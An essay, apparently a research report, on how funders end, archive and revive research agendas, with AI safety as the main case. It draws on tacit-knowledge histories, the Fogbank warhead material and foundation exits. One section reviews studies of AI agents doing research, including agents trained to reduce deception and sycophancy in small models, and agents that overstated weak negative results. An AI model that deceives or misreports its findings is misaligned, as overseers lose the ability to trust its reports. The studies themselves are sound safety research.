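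*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that the penalty for changing fields appears as early as admission to doctoral programmes, where applicants from another discipline do worse although they have little expertise or reputation to lose. There is suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline removes about three-quarters of this disadvantage. Those who do get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional impact. The finding on impact weakens the usual defence of risky moves, which is that a few great successes will make up for the rest.

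*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used NIH grants reserved for particular topics to estimate how much funding it takes to draw scientists away from their current direction, and concluded that even a small change requires a lot. A 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a one-standard-deviation change, "a qualitatively small difference", takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract omits that figure and describes the switching costs only as large. It adds that targeted grants may still be worth their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them.

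In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers describes how he isolated the effect of winning NIH funding by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their work was closer to the topic NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

These drawbacks count against rescue as well as closure. A rescue that expands a team from three people to ten needs seven recruits, most of whom will be changing research direction. If they behave like NIH's grantees, some will return to their earlier topics when the rescue grant ends. The same tendency could help a funder who suspends an agenda, since researchers who took other work may still be drawn to their old problem and be fairly easy to call back.

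However, Myers's price mostly measures reluctance to switch topics. His scientists could refuse a targeted grant and carry on as before, so the grant had to be large enough to draw them away from work they preferred. A researcher whose agenda has lost its funding doesn't have that alternative, and an ordinary salary may be enough. She would still be less productive while she learns the new topic, and Hill and colleagues tried to measure that loss.

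### A mathematician who moves to empirical work

In this example, which uses invented figures, a mathematician who has spent ten years on the theory of agency is considering experiments on trained models. An established empirical researcher produces work worth $1 million a year. The mathematician would produce 40 per cent of that in her first year and 70 per cent in her second, then either catch up fully or stay at 70 per cent. If she continues with theory, her expected output is worth $0.6 million a year. Her salary is the same either way, so it does not affect the comparison.

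| Years in which the work still matters | Stays in theory | Moves and catches up | Moves and stays at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.2m | $1.1m | $1.1m |
| 3 | $1.8m | $2.1m | $1.8m |
| 5 | $3.0m | $4.1m | $3.2m |
| 10 | $6.0m | $9.1m | $6.7m |

With two years left, moving isn't worth it, because she would spend both years learning. With five years left, moving gains $1.1 million if she catches up but only $0.2 million if she doesn't. Expecting transformative AI soon therefore weakens the case for redeployment, though it usually weakens the case for staying too, because theoretical results tend to come late. If the $0.6 million depends on a breakthrough that would take at least three years, staying is worth close to nothing over two years and she should move.

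The funder can reduce the loss from the move. If working beside an experienced experimentalist halved her loss in each of the first two years, she would produce $1.55 million over those two years, well above the $1.2 million from staying. The admissions study gives some evidence that a connection in the new field helps, though a recommendation letter is different from a collaborator. Paying part of the experimentalist's salary would probably help her more than a retraining stipend. AI systems that write code may also shorten the first year, since programming is a large part of what she lacks, but they won't identify which experiments are worth running.

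She could also make a smaller move, into the theory of how networks learn or the statistics of model evaluations. She would keep most of her mathematical tools, and Hill and colleagues' evidence suggests that her work would lose less impact than after a longer move. The funder should ask what such a position would produce before assuming that her only options are agent theory and writing training code. It will also need to ask her whether she wants the work. The example assumes that she accepts a new job in the field, but some of the theorists who left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had offers outside the field or plans of their own.

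## Historical evidence on how research knowledge is lost and recovered

Applying the rule for upkeep requires an estimate of how much faster a restart would be with good records or a few people who remember the work. No study appears to have measured this for a research agenda. The closest evidence comes from attempts to rebuild lasers, bombs and reactors from what others had left behind.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

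Sociologists of science contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols, so a stranger can learn it from a document. Riding a bicycle depends on tacit knowledge, since most people who ride well could not explain how they do it.

In the classic study *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed laboratories trying to copy a new kind of carbon dioxide laser. The scientists were competent and had published descriptions to work from, but nobody got a laser working from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all dealt personally with someone who had a working laser. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough, and even an experienced adviser did not guarantee success. A programme officer who supervised an agenda for six years without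 running an experiment is therefore a poor person to rely on for its revival.

Missing know-how can delay the replication of a result for years. A group at Moscow State University measured how long a small sapphire cylinder keeps ringing after someone sets it vibrating, and Western laboratories failed to match its ringing times for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999. Part of the skill is holding the crystal so that the support absorbs little energy. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

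In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if weapons design stopped and no new generation of designers learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense. Rebuilding them, they argued, would be closer to reinventing than copying.

The Soviet Union and Britain both took longer to copy the American atomic bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. The Soviet team needed four years, even with a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Fuchs's information gave the Soviets the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel, but the project's leader said they still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The British took five years, although they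 had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos and wrote a working manual from memory when they got home. They could list the bomb's components, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode.

These comparisons overstate the role of tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce plutonium, and Britain had far less money. MacKenzie also concedes that the first tests abroad all seem to have worked, which counts against a strong version of the thesis. The copiers knew from written sources that a bomb was possible and roughly what it looked like, which helped them avoid some dead ends but saved them little of the practical work.

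### Fogbank

The best-documented case of an organisation forgetting its own work is Fogbank, the codename for a classified material in the American W76 submarine warhead. The government made it in the 1980s and shut the plant once the last warhead was finished. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, decided to make more for a refurbishment programme. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that NNSA had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew how to run production had retired or left, and contractors had dismantled the buildings except for a small pilot plant.

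NNSA understood the danger and made a sensible plan to build the new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material as a fallback. It carried out little of this plan. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the relearning time. Managers stopped the pilot work in 2003 to pay for other warheads and resumed it a year later. They had dropped the substitute in 2000 because they were confident of making Fogbank again, although the agency had warned in its review of an earlier warhead that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

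In March 2007 the final batches of Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, turned out to be faulty. The first refurbished warhead, due that September, came a year late. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises an article by Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, that explains the faults. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their modern version produced a purer material than the old one, but the warhead needed the impurity. The original workers could hardly have recorded this, since it seems nobody knew the impurity mattered.

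GAO put the cost of the episode at $69 million:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22m |
| Developing the substitute material | $23m |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby for a year | $24m |

Only the first item is strictly a cost of relearning, and none of the three includes the cost of the new plant. The total is about 2 per cent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the whole programme to cost. The delay did more harm than the extra spending, because the Navy had to replace ageing parts in old warheads while it waited, and NNSA had to plan a faster production rate with less room for error.

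Defenders of the weapons laboratories' competence read the case differently. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO had documented terrible management but had not shown any lack of technical expertise. That is at least half right. GAO noted that the plant opened late by almost exactly the length of the programme's delay, so two full years of practice might have given staff time to deal with the surprise about the impurity without a delay, though the surprise would still have come. The lesson for a funder who restarts an agenda is to allow time for relearning even if the records look complete, and to protect that time when other projects run short.

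By 2007, computer models had improved enough for NNSA to develop a substitute that it had been unable to validate in 2000. The substitute was meant to be cheaper and easier to make. Before funding a restart, a funder should ask whether newer methods offer an easier way to reach the old agenda's goal.

### How fast skills fade

Fogbank shows what an organisation had lost after about a decade, but not how quickly. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) estimated a rate from the labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner. Manufacturers normally need fewer hours per aircraft as they build more. Lockheed's hours rose again when production slowed, and Benkard found that a model in which experience fades fits the record much better than the standard learning curve. He estimated that a firm keeps only about 61 per cent of its accumulated experience from one year to the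 next. Some of what workers learned on one version of the aircraft also failed to carry over to the next.

At that rate, half the experience is gone in about 17 months, and 23 per cent is left after three years. Suppose, for illustration, that a team's labour per unit falls by 20 per cent each time its experience doubles. A team that stopped for three years would need about 60 per cent more labour per unit than before.

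The figure doesn't apply directly to research, because thousands of people assembling airliners lose skill through layoffs and reassignment in ways that five researchers may not. The broader lesson does apply: Lockheed lost skill even though it kept the drawings and most of the organisation and never stopped building.

A warm core of three people who only answer emails and read the literature will forget how to run the experiments, at an unknown rate, just as they would in another job. A core that reruns part of the work every few months costs more in computing and staff time but is more likely to be able to run the experiments when the funder needs it to. People also forget fastest at the start, so a funder who is unsure whether to preserve an agenda cannot wait two years to decide.

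### Revivals from the record

Some fields have been revived mostly from written records. From 1965 to 1969, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a small reactor whose fuel was dissolved in molten salt instead of sealed in solid rods. The US government ended the wider programme in the 1970s. The engineers had written regular progress reports that covered both their successes and their problems, including cracks that a fission product caused in the reactor's metal. In the 2000s Kirk Sorensen, a NASA engineer who had come across the idea in an old book, helped to get the reports scanned and put online.

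The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched a molten-salt programme in 2011 that drew heavily on the Oak Ridge design. Its 2-megawatt experimental reactor in Gansu province started up in October 2023. In the United States, Kairos Power is building a test reactor that uses a similar salt as coolant but has solid fuel.

The Chinese revival of molten salt reactors is a success for written records. Few of the original engineers were still working in 2011, when the revival began, and it could not have started if the reports had been thrown away. Oak Ridge went from starting the design to starting the reactor in about five years, while the Chinese programme took twelve, under modern safety rules and with its own version of the special alloy to develop. The Chinese did not depend on the reports alone, because they also had a cooperation agreement with Oak Ridge. Like those who copied the atomic bomb,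 they knew from the start that the design could work.

A paper can also go unread for years and then become important. In 2015 Qing Ke and three colleagues published *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, which searched 22 million papers from more than a century for this pattern. Earlier studies had set arbitrary thresholds for how long a paper must go with few citations and how many it must then receive. Ke and colleagues instead drew a straight line on each paper's citation graph, from its count in the year of publication to its count in the year it was cited most. For each year, they measured how far the actual count fell below the line and divided that gap by the year's citations (or by one, if there were none). They added up the results to get the paper's "beauty coefficient".

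Suppose a paper gets no citations until its thirtieth year, when it gets 60. The line from publication to that peak rises by two citations a year. The yearly gaps between the line and the paper's actual citations are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 58, which add up to a coefficient of 870. A paper whose citations climb steadily along the line scores zero. The scores of the 22 million papers form a continuous range with a long upper tail, so there is no natural cut-off between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and delayed recognition is less exceptional than earlier work had suggested. Many of the highest scorers gained citations late because another discipline found a use for them. One near the top is a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide, which chemists and physicists rediscovered when graphene became fashionable in the 2000s.

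A recipe is close to ideal for revival because a stranger can follow it without knowing why its author wanted the product, and a theorem is similar. Citation counts also exaggerate how neglected an idea was. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis is another paper that scores high on delayed recognition, but the method was widely used for decades under other people's names. Work on the mathematics of agency is probably easier to revive from its papers than work on training tricks for a model that no longer exists, if the proofs were written out.

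These revivals are a biased sample. Sleeping beauties are by definition papers that were eventually recognized, so studies of them miss papers that deserved recognition and never got it. The molten salt work has a history because a reactor exists. A doctoral student who spends months trying to revive an old agenda from its papers and gives up will probably publish nothing, so the next student won't know that anyone tried. We know that Fogbank's revival was troubled because Congress had auditors who could demand the documents, and private foundations have no such auditors. Collins's laser study is more trustworthy because he visited laboratories that were failing as well as those that succeeded. His result is also the most discouraging about recovering knowledge from written records.

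### What an archive should hold

The histories suggest that a team should leave behind six things when it closes an agenda. The costs in the table are invented figures for a team of five at $5,000 per researcher-week.

| What the archive holds | Work needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The problem, stated for an outsider | 4 weeks of writing, and 1 for a reader from another field to test it | $25,000 |
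| Failed attempts and why they failed | 2 weeks from each member | $50,000 |
| Code, data and a clean rerun | 8 weeks, and $20,000 of computing | $60,000 |
| Recorded discussions with an index | 3 weeks | $15,000 |
| Reachable people | 3 paid days a year from each of three former members, for five years | $45,000 |
| A condition for reopening | 1 week | $5,000 |

Whoever revives a stalled agenda is likely to come from a field the team never considered, as the sleeping beauties show, so the team should describe the problem without its own jargon. The description should say what a solution would let someone do and which assumptions the team never tested. The best check is to have a physicist or statistician read it and explain the problem back.

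Journals usually leave out failed attempts. A record of one needs to include the reason for the failure, because a later reader has to judge whether that reason still applies. An entry that reads "The probe did not generalise" is nearly useless. A reader can work out what to try with more money if the entry reads "The probe failed on models above seven billion parameters, we could afford only two training runs, and we suspect the labels were at fault."

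Code becomes unusable sooner than written documents do, because libraries change and companies withdraw old models. The team should therefore keep the weights of any open model it used and save the outputs of any closed one. A 2016 Microsoft column on Fogbank and software recommended writing "revival documentation" on how to set up and configure a system, and warned that vital context starts to disappear almost as soon as the work stops. A clean rerun, on a new machine and by someone who did not write the code, exposes steps that the original team performs without noticing.

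Nobody would have thought to write down that Fogbank needed its impurity, but a long recording of two technicians at work might have captured something odd about how they cleaned the material. A recording of researchers arguing over a confusing result might likewise capture details they would leave out of their notes. Such recordings are tedious to use, though transcription software has made them searchable. If the recordings don't help either, the reader can ask a former member of the team, and Collins's result implies that the members on call must be those who got the experiments to work.

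The condition for reopening names a reviving event, as a warm core's terms should, and the person who will watch for it.

The total is $200,000, or about two months of the team's budget. People are scarcer than money in AI safety, so the 27 weeks of lost research matter more than the money. If a researcher produces work worth $1 million a year, the archive costs about $0.6 million. In the earlier upkeep example, good records cut the cost of a cold restart by $4 million, and a reviving event had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year. On those figures, the archive would pay for itself in about 18 months, or in six years if the records saved only $1 million.

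Together, the molten-salt and laser cases make a saving between those two figures seem plausible, but they cannot settle the question. A team that can afford to archive only part of its work should write up the problem and the failed attempts, because outsiders cannot reconstruct them. Ideally, it should write up each failure in the month it happens, before people start looking for new jobs. It should also publish unless the material is dangerous. Strangers revived molten salt by reading public reports, which they could not do with the research MIRI chose not to publish.

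### Whether AI systems can restart an archived agenda

AI agents can read a thousand pages in an afternoon and readily repair someone else's code, but the 2026 experiments support using them to revive only some stalled agendas.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credits and a computing budget, and asked for a publishable paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

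The agents started well, with hypotheses close to the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-made datasets and reported the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they finished with more than half their credits left. When automated reviewers pointed out design flaws, the agents mostly added caveats.

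This would be a dangerous way to revive an agenda. An agent could run one weak test of an old idea, conclude that it doesn't work, and write a confident negative report that discourages the next person from trying it. A good list of failed attempts would help an agent avoid repeating them. It would probably help less with the agents' other problems, because the automated reviews had already identified much of what was wrong with their work and the agents could not use that feedback.

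The sample is only two papers. The reviewers knew that a machine had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software gave similar results. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more of them, so the result may soon be out of date.

Agents do far better when they can see from a score whether they are improving. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five agents to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, saw its score on several public benchmarks and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten faults,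 and they held up on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best method beat the best idea from 28 experienced people on every fault that people worked on. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score and the people 20 per cent. The result is less impressive than it looks, because the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that it isn't a direct comparison. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees at the study's rate of $4 an hour, less than the $1,200 it would pay one person for eight hours, though computing for the training runs is extra.

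Each attempt in the study began in a fresh session, so an agent knew about earlier work only from a memory file, a shared forum and the code that other agents had posted. In effect, it restarted the project from written records dozens of times and kept making progress. Agents also had to describe each method in full before seeing its result and could not edit the description afterwards. A human team could copy that rule for its log of failed attempts.

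The agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own. If an agenda has a good benchmark, the benchmark may be the part most worth preserving.

The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar on the theory of alignment, make nearly the same distinction. They expect AI to keep improving fastest at research inside an agreed framework, where it is easy to tell good work from bad, and to lag at finding the right question. They add that people struggle to judge intellectual work they could not do themselves, so progress would still depend on researchers who understand the problem. They have an interest in this conclusion because they train such researchers, and they offer no measurements. The two experiments are consistent with their claim, but people chose the question in both, so neither tested whether AI could find one.

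On this evidence, a funder who closes a benchmark-driven agenda, such as one on detecting deception in models, can probably rely on good code, data and tests, and have agents resume the work when there is a reason to. If the agenda is a mathematical theory of agency, the funder should expect agents to check its proofs and rebuild its software, but should still pay to keep its researchers reachable.

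Before the team disperses, the funder can already use an agent to test the archive, by giving it only the archive and asking it to reproduce the main result within a week. This is cheap, at the $3,000 of credits that Kirgis and colleagues allowed plus the cost of computing, and it tests the kind of engineering that their agents handled well. If the agent gets stuck, the person who knows the missing step is still available to explain it.

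## How foundations have ended their funding

To write the archive that a later revival needs, a team must learn early that its funding is ending and still be paid while it writes. Both conditions depend on how the funder leaves. AI safety has had few planned exits, but large American foundations regularly leave fields, and several have explained how they did it.

### The parts of an orderly exit

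Julia Stasch closed several major programmes at the MacArthur Foundation in 2015, including housing and juvenile justice, soon after she became its president. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, her staff first worked out four ways of ending support, which depended on the kind of money a group had received and for how long:

| Approach | Whom it suits | What the grantee gets |
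|---|---|---|
| Simple end | Early-stage work or a specific proposal, where the loss would not be a catastrophe | No further money |
| Tie-off grants | Groups with a longer relationship | Final grants over several years, worked out in close consultation |
| Legacy grants | Groups in a long-standing programme that is closing | Support over three or four years, and introductions to new funders |
| Capstone | Selected grantees | One last time-limited investment, such as a push to secure midwifery a place in Mexico's health system |

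A small grant for one set of experiments on a stalled agenda could simply end. A nonprofit that exists to pursue the agenda would need tie-off grants. A funder that wanted one decisive experiment before leaving could fund it as a capstone. Leaving properly is expensive, and Stasch said that MacArthur could spend more on legacy grants than it had spent before.

Staff at the Skillman Foundation in Detroit, the California Health Care Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts have published a framework of seven elements for responsible exits. They thought existing guides focused too much on the funder's experience, such as whether its reputation survived. In a 2026 interview with Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders, they advised foundations to consider how and when they might leave a field before entering it, and to tell grantees even if the plan is vague. The Hewlett Foundation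 did only part of this with its nuclear programme. It meant the programme to be temporary when it began in 2008 but set no end date, extended it in 2011 and made the last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

When Skillman left one of its funding areas, it reduced its grants over three years and gave more to the small and grassroots groups that stood to suffer most. It added separate money for fundraising and planning, because nonprofits tend to spend general grants on the people they serve and neglect their own survival. Similarly, researchers would probably spend an exit grant on more experiments, so a funder that wants an archive should pay for it separately.

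Foundations differ widely in how much notice and final funding they give. In 2019 the magazine Pacific Standard closed nine days after announcing that its main backer was leaving. The Open Society Foundations, which restructured in 2021, offered up to 18 months of final funding and expected to spend $400 million on it. The head of the Kataly Foundation, which intends to spend all its money within 10 to 15 years, told Inside Philanthropy that every funder should give at least a year's notice and an explanation, since grantees who get no reason easily blame themselves.

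Grantees also need to know why their funding is ending so they can plan. When the NoVo Foundation wound down much of its funding for women and girls in 2020, it blamed the falling value of its shares but also mentioned a "project of deep reflection". A group given the first reason might sensibly wait for the market to recover, while a group given the second should start looking for another funder immediately.

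When a foundation doesn't introduce a grantee to other funders, whether the grantee replaces the money depends partly on luck. Before its cuts, Open Society gave about $350,000 a year to the Legal Action Center, a nonprofit concerned with drug policy and criminal justice. The Center's head expected the money to be hard to replace, but the following year the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott gave the Center $8 million. Inside Philanthropy suspects that Scott noticed the group because its head was the only nonprofit leader the New York Times had quoted by name on the cuts.

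This advice rests mostly on experience and grantee interviews. Jaime Vazquez, who worked on the framework at Pew, concedes that funders rarely go back to measure an exit's long-term effects. His example of a funder that exited well is the Omidyar Network, his former employer, which a grantee praised to him in an interview. Skillman has at least commissioned an outside evaluation.

Foundations also design their exits to keep organisations running, which is the wrong aim if the funder thinks the idea has failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a funder giving an agenda $3 million a year ends its support over three years, paying $3 million, then $2 million, then $1 million, for a total of $6 million. This makes sense if the funder's priorities have changed, because other funders may value the work and need time to decide. If the funder has concluded that the agenda's central assumption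 is false, most of the $6 million pays for research it no longer believes in. Nine months of the full budget plus the $200,000 archive would cost less than half as much and let the researchers move sooner.

### MacArthur's withdrawal from nuclear security

The most thoroughly evaluated of these exits is MacArthur's departure from nuclear security, which it had supported since the 1980s. In the last phase, the foundation made a "Big Bet", a time-limited attempt to win an international agreement on the materials used in nuclear weapons. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, the consultancy ORS Impact concluded in 2020 that grantees had done a good deal to reduce nuclear risk, but that the foundation's investments offered no "line-of-sight" to the Big Bet goal. In February 2021 MacArthur told grantees that it would leave. It then spent about $30 million on a three-year capstone,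 including $12.8 million in flexible support for ten organisations that the rest of the field depends on.

ORS Impact followed the MacArthur Foundation's exit through 62 interviews between December 2022 and July 2024. MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that all ten core organisations had taken steps to raise money, and nearly half had found some replacement funding. Most still worried about carrying on as before, though a couple felt confident. A couple felt that their organisation or the field was in crisis. In another part of the capstone, a few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

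The evaluators rated progress with the ten core organisations as "good", the best rating they gave. But the goal was to offer these groups flexible support, which a foundation can largely do by giving them grants. The interviews ended when the final grants did, so the evaluation doesn't cover how many of the groups shrank or closed afterwards.

MacArthur's staff concluded that a foundation ending its funding should plan the exit concretely from the start and communicate it clearly, involve people on the ground more deeply in the strategy, and keep coordinating with the foundations that remain.

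MacArthur's grantees were polite about how it ended their funding but unhappy that it did. In Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, the head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said she was grateful for three years' warning but that the exit was proving disruptive. John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had not expected it, but thought his organisation could adjust. He also said he was keeping communication open in case MacArthur reconsidered, which is a reason to discount some of the gratitude.

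The effect on the field's total funding is hard to establish. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private funding at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million. She expected a gap of only $5 million after 2023, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give about $10 million a year. But the Future Fund, FTX's charity, was to supply that money, and after FTX collapsed Longview had only about $500,000 for nuclear weapons policy in 2023, according to Todd in *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*. Todd put the field's funding at $30 million a year, down from $50 million, which is roughly Toma's total minus MacArthur's share.

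*Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger*, an opinion piece in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, put MacArthur's share of one year's funding at nearly 60 per cent, about twice what Toma's averages imply. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists yearly totals that fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020, before MacArthur announced its exit. Those totals come second-hand from a database, and a few large grants can change a year's total substantially, but they suggest that the field was already shrinking.

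In April 2025, more than four years after the announcement, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview and others launched a joint fund of $10.2 million over two years (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). Per year, that is about a third of what MacArthur used to give, and some of it comes from funders who were already in the field. The members see the same applications and can match one another's money, but each makes its own funding decisions. Persbo and Seyle, who work for PAX sapiens, one of the members, write in *Reclaiming Relevance* (2025) that this could attract new donors.

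### How Open Philanthropy has ended grants

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has also ended funding, mostly on a smaller scale. In 2016 it recommended $300,000 over two years for Future of Research, a group that wanted to improve how science works. It later recommended an "exit grant" of $150,000, equal to one year at the old rate, while the group looked for other money. It explained that it had given science policy less attention than it expected and did not feel able to evaluate the group's work properly.

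Open Philanthropy also rarely has clear evidence that a grant has failed. In *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, Davis (2018) described informal calls with grantees about every six months, and reported that most grants, especially those for building a field or influencing policy, produced no major update either way. Staff had learned little from close tracking because many of their grants were long shots that would usually fail through no fault of the grantee. But a funder with so little contact will often have to wind down an agenda without knowing why it stalled.

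In November 2022, after FTX collapsed and Meta's shares fell, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to longtermist work (efforts to protect the long-run future, including AI safety and biosecurity). Karnofsky (2023) explains in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* how it set a new bar for grants. Team leaders ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, and some from FTX-linked funders, by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, since the first $1 million might do far more good than the next. They then sorted the grants into tiers and compared the cost of funding each tier with what the available capital could sustain for decades.

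About 40 per cent of the past money would clearly have qualified under the new bar, or about 70 per cent counting the conditional fifth tier. Karnofsky took 55 per cent as a reasonable estimate and stressed that the rest of the grants had not been bad. A group could therefore lose its funding even if its work had not changed. Under the stopping rule, this happens when the best alternative use of the money improves. If a dollar elsewhere now does one and a half times as much good, the hypothetical $5 million agenda should close when its chance of being viable falls to 37.5 per cent instead of 25.

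Ranking parts of a grant works well for a group with enough people, because later money adds less than the first. For a group below critical mass, later money may add more, since $1 million might keep two people busy to little effect while $3 million might make the group productive. A ranking that assumes diminishing returns will tend to leave such a group on a small continuing grant.

When asked whether a wave of closures would follow, Karnofsky said he expected more closures than usual and that Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan.

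In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, left a few areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grantmaking and stopped expanding into new ones by default. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. Good Ventures said that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders believed in and had time for. Some readers took this as a polite way of saying that the donors did not value the rest. Moskovitz replied that every cause drew on his limited energy, which was harder to give to causes he lacked conviction about. He preferred that someone who felt strongly about insect welfare, for example, take it over.

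The announcement did not list all the areas, and would-be donors asked for a full list in the comments. One area it did list as something Good Ventures would not fund was research on whether digital minds could matter morally. By October 2025 Good Ventures had become willing to fund that research. Anyone who had left the subject because of the announcement left too early, which is a reason for a departing funder to say what would change its mind.

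### Whether grantees can rely on a promised exit grant

In a forum discussion about careers in AI safety, one critic advised readers to give little weight to Open Philanthropy's assurances of future grants or an exit grant. The critic thought the same of most funders' assurances, but believed people trusted Open Philanthropy more than its record deserved and that its priorities could shift for political or reputational reasons. The critic recommended negotiating two or three years of funding, or finding a second funder as a backup, before giving up a job.

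A staff member replied that the career-change programme normally makes single grants, most for less than a year. They said most recipients know this, and that probably most find paid work within a year. The critic agreed that short grants were often reasonable. But the staff member didn't address exit grants, and the Future of Research grant shows only that Open Philanthropy has made at least one.

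A funder can remove most of the doubt by putting the exit grant in the original agreement. For example, the agreement for a team on $1 million a year might include a clause that pays $500,000 automatically if the funder declines to renew. The researchers would not have to rely on a programme officer who may have left by the time they need the money. The clause limits the funder's freedom somewhat, but only if it decides to leave.

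### What a dominant funder owes the field

A year's notice and a final grant may be enough when a funder pays for a small part of a field. But MacArthur had been the main support for several groups with few other large funders, and Toma called it a "keystone". It had also become more important as others left. Persbo and Seyle recall that 75 foundations were funding international security in 1984 and only 25 in 1994.

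John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, argues that a foundation which never ends programmes can never change its grantees. That seems right, and a permanent duty to stay would also deter funders from entering neglected fields. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association objects that progress on nuclear materials takes decades, so five to ten years is too short a test. Both can be right if a funder owes its grantees time and information rather than endless money. A dominant funder has the data to work out which groups have no other supporter, and could do so before announcing its exit. In the nuclear case, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, proposed paying an expert to study the funding gap, which it expected to be about $7 million. It reasoned that if no important work was in danger, that money could go elsewhere.

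A foundation could also help other funders enter a field before it needs to leave. After the 2024 withdrawal, Open Philanthropy called such heavy dependence on one funder a structural risk. A critic who had tried to build alternative funding channels complained that Open Philanthropy had declined to support them and had discouraged the work. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. Another commenter thought it natural for Jaan Tallinn to pay for those channels, which mainly distributed his money.

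To replace MacArthur entirely, the other funders in Toma's $47 million field would have had to increase their giving by nearly half. A single AI safety agenda needs far less, perhaps $3 million a year, and several other funders could afford that. The larger obstacle is what they infer from the dominant funder's exit. Suppose another funder gives the agenda a 30 per cent chance of being viable, and believes that the dominant funder drops 60 per cent of hopeless agendas and 30 per cent of viable ones. The exit should lower its estimate to about 18 per cent, too low to justify the $5 million rescue. If the exit had nothing to do with the quality of the work, the estimate should stay at 30 per cent.

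MacArthur tried to keep its exit from being read as a judgment on the wider field, but only partly succeeded. Its 2020 evaluation included a warning that it did not assess the wider field, and the foundation says the report was one of several inputs to its decision. When SoGive, a British charity adviser, consulted experts about filling the gap, a minority said that MacArthur had left because its money had achieved too little, and that some "creative destruction" might be healthy. A commenter on Todd's post thought that they were reading too much into a finding about one strategy, and that internal politics and changed priorities had driven the exit. A funder that drops an agenda because of a missed target should say whether it doubts the agenda or only the target.

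Publishing more of the reasoning also has drawbacks. Some commenters asked Open Philanthropy to release its tiers so that other funders could see what it might be missing. Others feared that readers would mistake the tier of one grant for a rating of the whole organisation, and that a quick ranking would look more precise than it was. Several grantees volunteered to have their tiers published, but one withdrew the offer for fear of misreadings. Open Philanthropy could avoid most of these problems by telling each grantee its tier privately and letting it show other funders, although a group with a poor tier would probably not share it and other funders would draw their own conclusions.

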